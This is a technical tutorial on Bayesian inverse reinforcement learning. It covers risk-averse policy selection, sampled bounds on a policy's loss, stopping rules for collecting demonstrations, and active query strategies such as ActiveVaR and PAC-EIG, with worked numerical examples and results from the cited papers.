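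The first test of BROIL concerned a factory that can replace a machine's parts or let the machine age. Doing nothing has a low expected cost, but the cost distribution has a long tail that grows as the machine ages. With 2,000 draws from the prior and α = 0.99, the policy for λ = 1 never replaced anything. The policy for λ = 0 always replaced parts in the oldest of four states and sometimes did so in the two before it. Its expected return was slightly lower, but its tail was much shorter. A CVaR at 99% averages only the worst 20 of the 2,000 draws, so a user with a long-tailed distribution should repeat the calculation with new draws.

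The chosen policy also depends on which return the user wants to protect. In the second test, a demonstration showed that the expert preferred white cells to red ones, but not by how much. When BROIL maximised the tail of the return itself, its most cautious policy took a shortcut through a red cell, because the worst draws penalised white cells too and leaving quickly mattered most. Its most cautious policy avoided red altogether when it maximised the tail of the return minus the demonstrator's return, because the demonstrator had visited only white cells and any visit to red risked doing worse. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* warns that the method does not guarantee safety and that its policies may not match people's idea of cautious behaviour.

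### Planning for the worst case

An older approach ignores probabilities and chooses the policy with the best result under the worst reward function that the user considers possible. In the tile example, this planner takes the detour even if the tile is harmful in only one draw in a billion.

Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning (LPAL), which Umar Syed and colleagues published in 2008, compares the apprentice with the expert under the worst possible feature weights. If the absolute values of the weights may add up to at most 1 and their signs are unknown, the worst weights put everything on the feature whose total differs most between apprentice and expert. The apprentice therefore does best by matching the expert's total for every feature, so it earns only what the expert earns. In the red-and-white grid, LPAL avoided red cells, but to match the totals it moved so randomly that it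 often took a long time to finish.

BROIL had a better average and a better tail than LPAL and maximum entropy IRL in this grid. However, the comparison scored the policies on the same posterior that BROIL had optimised against, so it does not show which policy would do best under an independent true reward.

### Does caution help under the true reward?

Bajgar and colleagues made such a comparison when they tested QVIRL, the variational method described earlier. On their 100 random grids, they planned two policies from each method's posterior, one for the average reward and one for the CVaR of the worst 10%. Returns again run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for the optimal one. For the last two columns, they evaluated every policy using exact draws from ValueWalk.

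| Policy | Return under the true reward | Average return over the posterior | Average over the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, average reward | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, average reward | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, average reward | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Optimal for the true reward | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

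The first column is not directly comparable with the other two, because each grid's scale depends on its true reward.

With exact draws, caution made little difference. It improved the tail by 2.2 points, less than the standard error of either figure, and lowered the average return over the posterior by 4.4 points. The return under the true reward hardly changed. With QVIRL, caution lowered the average return by 17 points and barely improved the tail, which suggests that QVIRL represents the tail less accurately than the mean. With AVRIL, caution raised the return under the true reward by 59 points, but the cautious policy was still far worse than the others.

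The policy that is optimal under the true reward scores badly on the posterior's tail because the demonstrations left most states unvisited, and the policy passes through some that looked dangerous given the data but were not. A cautious learner has to avoid such routes until it has more demonstrations.

These rewards came from a normal distribution, which rarely produces extremely low values. Caution should help more in problems like the factory, where a few draws are far worse than the rest.

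### A bound on the loss of a given policy

Sometimes the policy already exists, and the user wants to know how much it could lose. Brown and Niekum answer this with a sampled bound in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It works for any policy, including one written by hand:

1. Draw N rewards from the posterior.
2. For each draw, compute the optimal value and the value of the chosen policy. The difference is the policy's loss under that draw.
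3. Sort the N losses from smallest to largest.
4. Return the loss at position k, which is slightly above the quantile that the user wants to bound.

PolicyWalk already finds the optimal policy for each draw, so step 2 needs little extra planning. If rewards are weighted sums of features, the user computes the chosen policy's discounted feature totals once and multiplies them by each draw's weights.

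Step 4 can't simply take the 950th of 1,000 losses as the 95% quantile, because by chance the 950th may lie below the true quantile about half the time. For 95% confidence, Brown and Niekum use

k = Nα + 1.645 · √(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up.

With N = 1,000 and α = 0.95, the index is 950 + 11.3 − 0.5, which rounds up to 961. The bound is the 961st smallest loss, which is the 40th largest.

The formula approximates an exact calculation. Each draw falls below the true quantile with probability α, so the number of draws below it follows a binomial distribution. The loss at position k is at least the quantile if at most k − 1 draws fall below it. The probability of this is 94.0% for k = 961, just short of the target, and 95.7% for k = 962. The published formula counts one draw too many, and adding ½ instead of subtracting it corrects the error.

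With few draws, only the largest loss can serve as a bound on the 95% quantile. This bound fails if every drawn loss is below the quantile, which happens with probability 0.95^N. That probability first drops below 5% at N = 59, so 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent draws. Bounding the 99% quantile with the same confidence requires at least 299. The approximate formula still returns a bound when there are fewer draws than this. With 30 draws, it returns the largest loss, which bounds the 95% quantile with only 79% confidence.

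More draws make the bound tighter. For "always go right" after one demonstration, the true 95% quantile of the loss is 9. With 59 draws, the bound is the largest loss, which is 18 about 80% of the time. With 1,000 draws, the bound is the 40th largest loss, which is almost always 9 because only about 26 draws have a loss of 18.

The bound thus contains two probabilities with different meanings. The 95% confidence describes the error from having a finite number of draws, and more computing reduces that error. The 95% quantile describes uncertainty about the reward, which further demonstrations can reduce but more computing cannot.

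### Grid and driving experiments

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random 9 × 9 grids, each with eight types of terrain and a randomly chosen true reward. The expert was optimal and each demonstration lasted 100 steps. As before, the absolute values of the feature weights added up to 1.

The loss can also be bounded using feature counts. If μ_E and μ_π are the discounted feature totals of the expert and the apprentice, the apprentice falls short of the expert by w · (μ_E − μ_π). Because of the limit on the weights, this is at most the largest gap in any single feature. The bound needs no sampler, but it assumes an optimal expert and covers even rewards that the demonstrations make very unlikely. On the grids, the sampled bounds were much tighter and levelled off after a few demonstrations.

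A formula by Syed and Schapire gives another upper bound on the loss for a given number of demonstrations. The table shows how far each of the two sampled bounds exceeded the true loss on average, but for the formula it shows the bound itself.

| | 1 demonstration | 5 | 9 | Grids where the bound held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled bound, 95% quantile | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| Sampled bound, 99% quantile | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
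| Syed and Schapire's formula | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

With these weights and γ = 0.9, no policy can lose more than 10, so the formula's figures are true but useless. Brown and Niekum calculate that it would take 23,146 demonstrations to bring the formula's bound down to 0.94. (The version printed in their appendix gives about half that number.)

The driving experiment tested whether the bound ranks policies correctly. The learner was given one demonstration of 100 steps, in which a car changed lanes at random but never hit another car or left the road. It then evaluated three policies. The first drives safely but tends to stay in the right lane, the second stays on the road but ignores other cars, and the third tries to hit them.

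| Policy | Collisions | Feature-count bound | Sampled bound, 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature-count bound ranks the safe policy last because that policy's lane use differs most from the demonstrator's, and the bound allows for a reward that depends only on lanes. The sampled bound ranks all three policies correctly because rewards that ignore collisions are improbable after a demonstration in which the driver kept steering around other cars.

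### When the bound fails

The binomial calculation requires independent draws, but a random walk produces correlated ones. The user should therefore base k on the effective sample size for large losses, not on the length of the chain. Even 10,000 steps can be equivalent to fewer than 59 independent draws, the minimum for the calculation.

The calculation also requires that the policy does not depend on the draws used to test it. BROIL chooses a policy that does well on its particular draws, so the losses on those draws are too low. Testing the policy on a second, independent set of draws avoids this.

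Even with perfect sampling, the guarantee holds only on average over the experts that the prior describes. In the left-or-right example, suppose the apprentice copies a single demonstration and reports 9 as a bound on the 95% quantile of its loss, so the loss should exceed 9 at most 5% of the time. Averaged over the nine equally likely candidate rewards, it does so 2.6% of the time. But if the expert's reward is (−1, 1), the expert goes left by mistake 12% of the time, and each time the apprentice loses 18. For this expert, the bound fails more than twice as often as it should.

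A wrong prior can make the bound fail every time. In the third-exit example with unlimited data, the user with the uniform prior calculates that taking the exit worth 0.5 per step loses at most 4.05 with 95% probability. If the user with the Beta prior is right, R is at least 1 and the loss is at least 4.5. More draws or more visits to the same junction would not reveal the error.

The bound depends just as much on the model of the expert. After one "right", changing β from 1/9 to 1/3 lowers the 95% quantile from 9 to 0 without any new data. Brown and Niekum found the same effect on their grids with an expert who acted at random 20% of the time. For β above 1 and up to 10, the bounds were highly accurate and still tighter than the feature-count bound. With β = 50, the bound was often below the true loss, because the sampler treated the expert's mistakes as deliberate choices. A user who is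 unsure about β should compute the bound for several plausible values and keep the largest.

Missing features can make the bound misleading too, but the bound can also reveal a bad policy that the average ranks first. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* computes a lower bound on a policy's return in Atari games by taking the 5% quantile over 200,000 draws. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing until the game timed out had the highest predicted average return, 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best trained policy. Its lower bound was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the trained policy.

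In Breakout, the bound ranked the policies wrongly. A policy that never released the ball scored 0 but had a lower bound of 1.0. A policy that scored 401 had a lower bound of −370, probably because the best demonstration had scored only 32 and the data contained nothing like its play. After the researchers added one ranked trajectory from each policy, the lower bounds changed to −13.5 for the first policy and 289 for the second. A poor bound may therefore mean that a policy is bad, or only that the demonstrations provide little information about it.

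### Deciding when there are enough demonstrations

The bound also gives a rule for when to stop collecting demonstrations. Tu Trinh, Haoyu Chen and Brown developed this rule in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. After each demonstration, the robot samples the new posterior, plans a policy for the most probable reward, and computes the bound. It stops asking for demonstrations when the bound is at or below a threshold ε.

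A threshold in reward units means little to a person who teaches a robot, so they divide each loss by the loss of a policy that acts at random:

normalised loss = (V\* − V^π) / (V\* − V^random).

An optimal policy scores 0 and a random one scores 1. When tasks never end, multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change the score. Bajgar and colleagues aim for a similar condition on their apprentice policy, the PAC guarantee on the unnormalised loss, but their learner keeps requesting demonstrations until its demonstration budget runs out.

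In the left-or-right example, a random policy loses half the difference between L and R. Going the wrong way loses all of it, so it scores 2 however large the difference is. If L = R, the formula divides zero by zero, and the program has to count the loss as zero. If the expert keeps going right, the probability that right is the wrong way is 0.146 after one demonstration, 0.058 after two and 0.022 after three. With α = 0.95 and a threshold of 0.5, the robot asks for a third demonstration and then stops.

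Checking after every demonstration does not invalidate the posterior, which depends on the data and not on the reason for stopping. But each check has about a 5% chance of underestimating the quantile through sampling error, so a user who checks 20 times has 20 chances of making that error. More draws make any such underestimate smaller.

Trinh and colleagues tested the rule on grids, a driving task, a lunar lander and a task with a lava pit, and compared it with two simpler rules. The first stops when the policy has not changed for several demonstrations. The second sets some demonstrations aside and stops when the policy agrees with all of them. In the grid and driving tasks, the new rule almost always stopped at the right time. Its F1 score was near 1, where 1 means no premature stops and no needless requests for demonstrations. It needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the second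 rule. The first rule stopped slightly earlier than the new rule in these tasks but was wrong much more often, because several similar demonstrations can leave a bad policy unchanged.

Older formulas require far more data than the new rule. For a normalised loss of 0.1 on a set of grids, Abbeel and Ng's formula requires about 1.6 million demonstrations, and Syed and Schapire's requires 3.7 million. The older formulas hold for every reward and need no prior. The new rule saves data partly by assuming a prior and a softmax expert, so it is only as reliable as those assumptions.

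The rule wrongly indicated success in fewer than 5% of cases until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

Trinh and colleagues also propose a stopping rule for robots that already have a safe policy. The rule is met when the new policy beats the old one by a chosen percentage with high probability. Its F1 scores were between 0.95 and 1. However, the formula divides by the old policy's value and gives the wrong sign if that value is negative, so an improvement from −10 to −5 comes out as −50%. Adding a constant to every reward also changes the percentage. The rule therefore suits only tasks where zero reward is meaningful and the old policy's value is positive.

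Eleven people then taught a simulated robot, with α = 0.95 and a threshold of 0.3. They rated the final policy from 1 to 5 without knowing which stopping rule had ended the teaching.

| | Loss bound | Unchanged policy | Demonstrations set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of states demonstrated, grid | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Share of states demonstrated, driving | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Rating, grid | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
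| Rating, driving | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The differences in demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. People made mistakes in 14% of their grid demonstrations and 8% of their driving demonstrations. Even so, the loss-bound rule needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from people than from the simulated expert, which chose states at random. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people tended to pick informative states.

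## Asking the expert for the most informative demonstrations

The people who taught the simulated robot may have picked informative states by instinct, but a learner with a posterior can calculate which states are informative. In active IRL, the learner selects a state, the expert responds with one action or a trajectory that starts there, and the learner updates its posterior before selecting another state. A response can only distinguish between sampled reward functions that predict different behaviour, so the learner should select states where those predictions differ.

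### What one answer is worth

The usual measure is the expected information gain (EIG). For a query about one action in state s, it is

EIG(s) = H(average policy) − average H(policy),

where both averages run over the draws and H is the entropy of the expert's action in s. The first term shows how hard the answer is to predict. The second is the part of that difficulty that comes from the expert's own noise, which would remain even if the learner knew the reward. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.

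Before any demonstration, the nine candidates in the left-or-right example predict "right" with an average probability of 0.5, so the first term is 1 bit. The entropy under a single candidate is 0.53 bits if L and R differ by 2, 0.84 if they differ by 1, and 1 if they are equal. The average is 0.824 bits, so one answer is expected to provide 1 − 0.824 = 0.176 bits. Identifying one of nine candidates takes 3.17 bits, but demonstrations from the start state can provide at most 2.20, however often the learner asks. The rest concerns the common level of L and R, which doesn't affect the expert's choice there.

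The table also includes a right-hand state with two identical actions.

| Query | Entropy of the answer | Information about the reward | Information about whether "right" is a best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, no demonstrations yet | 1 bit | 0.176 | 0.119 |
| Start, after ten "rights" | 0.63 | 0.024 | below 0.0002 |
| Right-hand state, at any time | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The expert picks between the identical actions at random under every candidate, so its answer is unpredictable and worthless.

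### Disagreement, binary search and risk

Manuel Lopes, Francisco Melo and Luis Montesano proposed the first active rule for IRL in 2009. For each state, the rule computes the action probabilities predicted by the sampled reward functions. It then selects the state where the distribution of these probabilities has the highest entropy and queries the expert there. In the example, the nine candidates predict five different policies at the start, with an entropy of 2.20 bits. This entropy measures how much unlimited queries at the start could reveal, so it can overstate what the next query will reveal.

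Bajgar and colleagues (2025) object that the rule can lead the learner to ask about a state where the best action is already certain. In their example, one action in the first state gives a reward of 5 or 7 with equal probability and the other gives 1, so the first action is certainly better. In the second state, each of two actions independently gives 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 otherwise, so the best action is uncertain. The first state scores 1.0 under the rule and the second scores 0.86, so the learner asks about the first.

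These numbers exaggerate the problem. Implementations sort the probabilities into bins, and Bajgar and colleagues used ten in their experiments. If the actions have no later consequences and β = 2, the expert takes the better action in the first state more than 99.9% of the time under either reward. Both predictions then fall into the same bin, so the first state's score drops to zero and the rule selects the second state. The objection still holds if the rewards are 1.5 or 2 instead of 5 or 7.

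Melo and Lopes developed the idea into a form of binary search in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The learner starts with a finite list of candidates, each naming a best action in every state. It usually asks about the state where the most popular action has the least support, with each candidate counted in proportion to its probability. If there were only two actions, the expert made no mistakes and every question split the candidates evenly, ten answers would single out one candidate from 1,000. Real experts do make mistakes, so an answer lowers the probability of the candidates that disagree with it instead of eliminating them.

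After t answers to a list of M candidates, the probability that the leading candidate is wrong is at most

M(1 − λ)^t, with λ = q · min{(1 − c)/2, 1/4}.

c is near 0 if the available queries split the candidates evenly and near 1 if they hardly split them. q depends on the expert's error rate and the error rate the learner assumes. If an expert with two actions is right 90% of the time and the learner assumes 80%, q is 0.375. With c at most 0.5, λ is 0.094, and 101 answers identify one of 1,000 candidates with 95% confidence. For a million candidates, the number rises only to 171.

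The theorem assumes that the true reward is among the candidates, that each candidate has exactly one best action per state, and that the learner overestimates the expert's error rate. It also assumes that a chain of states connects any two states, with at most one candidate changing its best action at each step. A rich reward space violates this last condition. If the rewards allow every policy, a grid with 100 states and 4 actions has 4^100 policies, and the expert's answer in one state gives no information about the others. Melo and Lopes conclude that the learner then has to ask about every state, and choosing the order gains almost nothing. Active learning helps when a few features or a restrictive prior make an answer in one state informative about others.

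Neither rule considers what a mistake would cost. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, base their rule, ActiveVaR, on the value at risk of the policy loss:

1. Sample rewards from the posterior and plan a policy for the most probable one.
2. For every possible starting state, compute that policy's loss under each draw and take a high quantile, such as the 95% quantile.
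3. Stop if the largest of these quantiles is below a threshold. Otherwise ask about the state that has it.

In one test grid, blue terrain is unavoidable from every state along the right edge. The 2009 rule selects two of these states in a row to query, because the expert's likely actions there vary across the sampled reward functions. ActiveVaR selects one of them and then a state beside yellow terrain, where the expert's answer can change how well the policy does. On 8 × 8 grids with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced the loss quickly.

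Brown and colleagues also tried a query in which the robot shows a trajectory and a person marks the good and bad parts. An earlier method, which maximises information about the reward, learned more per query than ActiveVaR. But it took 866 seconds (about 14 minutes) to choose each query, probably longer than a person would wait, while ActiveVaR took 0.01 seconds.

ActiveVaR can blame the wrong state for a loss. Bajgar and colleagues describe two decisions in a row, where the first earns 2 or −2 and the second 10 or −10, and the learner does not know which action is which. A policy that starts at the first decision can get both wrong, so for γ above 0.8 its value at risk is the larger, and ActiveVaR asks about the first decision. With γ = 0.9, a reliable answer there reduces the expected loss, averaged over the two starting states, from 10.5 to 9.5. An answer about the second decision would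 reduce it to 1. (The paper gives the initial loss as 6 + 10γ, but its own terms add up to 6 + 5γ.)

### PAC-EIG

Maximising information about the whole reward wastes queries on details that no longer affect the apprentice's behaviour. In the example, after the expert has chosen "right" ten times, another query at the start still yields 0.024 bits about the reward. Almost all of this information is about how much better the right side is, but the apprentice's choice depends only on which side is better.

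PAC-EIG, the rule that Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2025, counts only information about the apprentice's possible mistakes. For each state s and alternative action a, it labels the apprentice's action π(s) by how much better the alternative would be:

- correct, if Q\*(s, a) is no higher than Q\*(s, π(s));
- approximately correct, if Q\*(s, a) is higher by less than (1 − γ)ε;
- not correct, if it is higher by (1 − γ)ε or more.

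The threshold comes from the PAC guarantee, because if no single decision loses more than (1 − γ)ε, the discounted losses add up to at most ε. While it is still asking, the apprentice takes the action most likely to be optimal in each state. It chooses the next query whose answer is expected to give the most information about all the labels together.

Targeting the apprentice's total loss would be simpler but would not work, because the loss can be certain even when the best action is unknown. Suppose a safe action returns 0, and two others return 50 and −100 in unknown order. The safe action has the best average return, and its loss is certain to be 50. A rule that targets uncertainty about the loss would therefore never select a demonstration to find out which action returns 50. The labels remain uncertain because they compare the safe action with each alternative separately.

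To compute the score, a program labels every draw, groups the draws with identical labels, and averages the predicted action probabilities within each group. It then measures how much better the group averages predict simulated answers than the overall average does. The sampler has already done all the planning this needs. In a large grid, however, nearly every draw may have its own combination of labels, in which case the score equals the information about the whole reward.

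For trajectories, the published formula multiplies the group's average probabilities at each step, which treats the steps as independent. If two draws in a group assign "right" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at each step, the formula gives two "rights" in a row a probability of 0.25, while the correct average is 0.41. An implementation should compute each draw's probability for the whole trajectory and average those.

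### How many queries the theorem allows

Bajgar and colleagues prove that PAC-EIG eventually reaches the guarantee, and they bound the expected number of queries. The proof has three steps:

1. If the apprentice fails the guarantee, its total loss is at least ε with probability above δ. In each such case, some decision loses at least (1 − γ)ε. With S states, one state must therefore have a probability of at least δ/S of such a mistake.
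2. In that state, the apprentice's action has a probability of at least 1/A of being best, where A is the number of actions. A softmax expert would behave measurably differently if it were best than if it were a mistake, so the answer carries a minimum amount of information.
3. The labels for all possible policies contain at most S·A(A − 1)·log 3 of information at the start. Dividing by the minimum gain per query limits the number of queries.

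The result is

4 log 3 · A³(A − 1)⁴ S² / [δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²].

For 100 states, 5 actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is about 9 trillion queries. In an experiment with these settings, a variant of PAC-EIG needed about 50. The bound is loose because it assumes that every answer carries the smallest possible amount of information. Bajgar and colleagues do not claim that it is tight. In practice, it means that the rule cannot get stuck before the guarantee is met.

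The theorem assumes finite states and actions, known dynamics, an exact posterior and a softmax expert with known β. It also covers trajectories, because each one includes the expert's action at its starting state. Much of the earlier theory on the number of expert queries assumed a perfectly rational expert, who needs to be asked only once about each state, although Melo and Lopes's bound allowed for mistakes.

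### Tests on grids

The first test used a small grid with a goal worth 100, three kinds of obstacle with unknown penalties, and a "jail", a state that the agent can never leave and where all five actions have the same effect. Bajgar and colleagues compared their rules with one from 2023 by Sehee Kweon, Himchan Hwang and Frank Park, which selects the trajectory with the highest expected action entropy. That rule uses only the first term of the EIG formula. In jail the expert acts uniformly at random, which gives the maximum entropy at every step, so the rule selected the jail for every query and the demonstrations provided no useful information. PAC-EIG and Reward-EIG, a rule that maximises information about the reward, both led to an optimal policy within 10 queries in all 16 runs.

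On 10 × 10 grids with random rewards and only two starting states, the expert gave one action per query. The best rule was the variant of PAC-EIG that multiplies each possible loss by how often the apprentice visits the state. By query 50 it reached zero loss under the true reward and met the guarantee for ε = δ = 0.1. Plain PAC-EIG did worse, performing about as well as Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR. The variant's advantage thus came from giving little weight to states the apprentice seldom visits, but the theorem is proved for plain PAC-EIG.

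When every state of an 8 × 8 grid was a possible start, Reward-EIG, the PAC-EIG rules and ActiveVaR performed about equally well, and all of them beat the 2009 rule. The action-entropy rule largely stopped improving after about 50 queries, because it kept querying states with several equally good actions.

Sampling the posterior took between 5 seconds and 5 minutes per query, and computing the scores took almost no time. At 5 minutes per query, sampling for a run of 150 queries would take more than 12 hours.

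### Approximate posteriors and Lunar Lander

The query rules use uncertainty about Q-values, so the choice of approximate posterior matters. Bajgar and colleagues, who published QVIRL in 2026, tested it with Reward-EIG on 8 × 8 grids, with up to 30 queries and five-step trajectories. QVIRL learned almost as fast as exact sampling with ValueWalk. AVRIL stopped improving after 10 queries, which is consistent with its overconfidence. AVRIL also has no distribution over Q-values, so the program had to sample rewards from it and solve a planning problem for each.

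The next experiment used Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft with eight continuous state variables has to land on a pad. The learner began with one expert trajectory. For each query, it chose one of 100 starting states taken from expert recordings and received ten steps of expert behaviour from that state. Over 10 runs, QVIRL learned substantially faster with either Reward-EIG or ActiveVaR than with random queries.

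This shows that active queries can work beyond small grids, but random choice was the only baseline, and PAC-EIG was not tested. The simulator also had to place the craft in any requested position and motion, which is rarely possible with a real vehicle.

### Changing the environment

Adding the third exit, with a known reward of 0.5 per step, makes it possible to distinguish (−1, 0) from (0, 1), which no query in the original left-or-right environment can do. A strictly optimal expert takes that exit under (−1, 0) but goes right under (0, 1), so one answer is enough. A softmax expert with β = 1/9 takes that exit 55% of the time under the first reward and 31% under the second, so about 25 visits typically give odds of 20 to 1 for the true candidate.

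In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) ask how much such experiments can reveal about the reward when the expert is optimal. They set aside the reward's scale and any constant added to the reward in every state, because neither affects the optimal policy in any environment.

If the learner may design any dynamics it likes, it can find everything else in two stages:

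1. Pair up the states and let the expert choose between the two in each pair. Repeating this with the winners finds the state with the highest reward, and a similar knockout finds the lowest.
2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying for ever and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best one otherwise. Adjust α by binary search until the expert is nearly indifferent, which places the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

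One experiment tests many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only as log(S/ε) for S states and an accuracy of ε. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 20 experiments are enough. But the expert has to reveal an optimal policy for each of 20 artificial worlds, including which gambles it would accept. The method also fails if the expert has no preferences, because its arbitrary choices can look purposeful.

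Experimenters can often choose only from a limited set of environments. A psychologist studying a mouse, for example, can move the walls of a maze but cannot make the mouse jump across it. In this setting, Amin and Singh repeatedly choose the environment that is guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of rewards. This greedy rule needs at most n · ln(V/ε) experiments to come within ε of what the best plan with n experiments can guarantee, where V is the initial volume. Finding the best next maze exactly is impractical, so the program compares sampled mazes and sampled rewards.

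The test used 10 × 10 mazes with one state worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth 0. Even the best result from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 in some state. A second maze can reveal a ratio between rewards that can't be learned from the first. For example, if the mouse prefers a place y four steps away to a place x eleven steps away, and the discount factor γ is 0.8, then y is worth more than 0.8⁷ = 21% of x.

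Adding known rewards requires less control over the world. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the expert maximises the sum of its own fixed reward and a task reward that the learner knows. The known reward fixes the scale of the unknown one, leaving only a harmless constant undetermined. In the left-or-right example, the learner could offer a bonus for each step spent on the left and gradually raise it. An optimal expert switches to the left when the bonus reaches R − L.

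If the learner sets the task rewards, it can run this search in all states at once. When rewards lie between −1 and 1, the learner can find every state's reward to within 0.01 from seven demonstrations, regardless of the number of states. Each demonstration must show the optimal choice in every state, and the environment must let the expert either stay put or move to a reference state.

When someone else chooses the tasks, the learner proposes a policy for each, and the expert steps in only if its loss exceeds ε. Amin and colleagues keep an ellipsoid that contains all the rewards still possible, and plan for the reward at its centre plus the task reward. (Their pseudocode omits the task reward at this point, but the proof needs it.) Each correction cuts the ellipsoid through its centre. With d unknown rewards, the expert therefore has to intervene at most

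2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d/ε)

times, or about 1,065 times for d = 10 and ε = 0.1. No method can avoid on the order of d log(1/ε) interventions in the worst case. The learner may never identify the reward, since the tasks may all be alike, but then it has no need to. The expert has to notice every costly policy, which is a demanding job if the tasks are long.

### Two environments and a noisy expert

A maximum-entropy expert reveals the size of its preferences through its action frequencies, so two environments can be enough. Each one determines the reward up to potential shaping. Cao and colleagues prove that if the environments or their discount factors differ in the right way, only a constant remains undetermined. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping: identification fails if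 one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn the same reward into the same new reward. In symbols, the equations

V(s) − γ₁ · E₁[V(s′)] = W(s) − γ₂ · E₂[W(s′)], for every state and action,

must have no solutions except constant V and W.

These are SA linear equations with 2S unknowns. A user can test the condition before collecting any demonstrations by checking whether the matrix of the equations has rank 2S − 1 (Rolland and colleagues, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

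Changing only the discount factor can distinguish an expert who receives a reward of 1 for each step spent on the right from one who receives a single reward of 9 for arriving there. With γ = 0.9, both go right 73% of the time. With γ = 0.5, the first goes right 53% of the time and the second still 73%. But the change does not distinguish the reward functions (−1, 0) and (0, 1), because the expert still never returns to the start.

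Adding a door from the right-hand state back to the start would, in principle, distinguish the rewards (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A softmax expert with β = 1/9 prefers to stay on the right under (0, 1), and does so 52.5% of the time, but is indifferent under (−1, 0). Reaching odds of 20 to 1 between the two rewards would take about 2,400 visits, compared with 25 for the third exit. The rank test determines only whether unlimited data would identify the reward, so a user choosing between two environments that pass it should also compare their expected information gains.

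These results require the same reward in both environments and a correct β for each expert. Some ambiguity about the reward remains however many environments are used. If an expert dislikes rain but cannot influence the weather, the dislike lowers the value of every policy equally and never shows in the expert's behaviour. Rolland and colleagues also consider the weaker goal of planning in one particular third environment, for which the remaining ambiguity matters only if it changes the best policy there.
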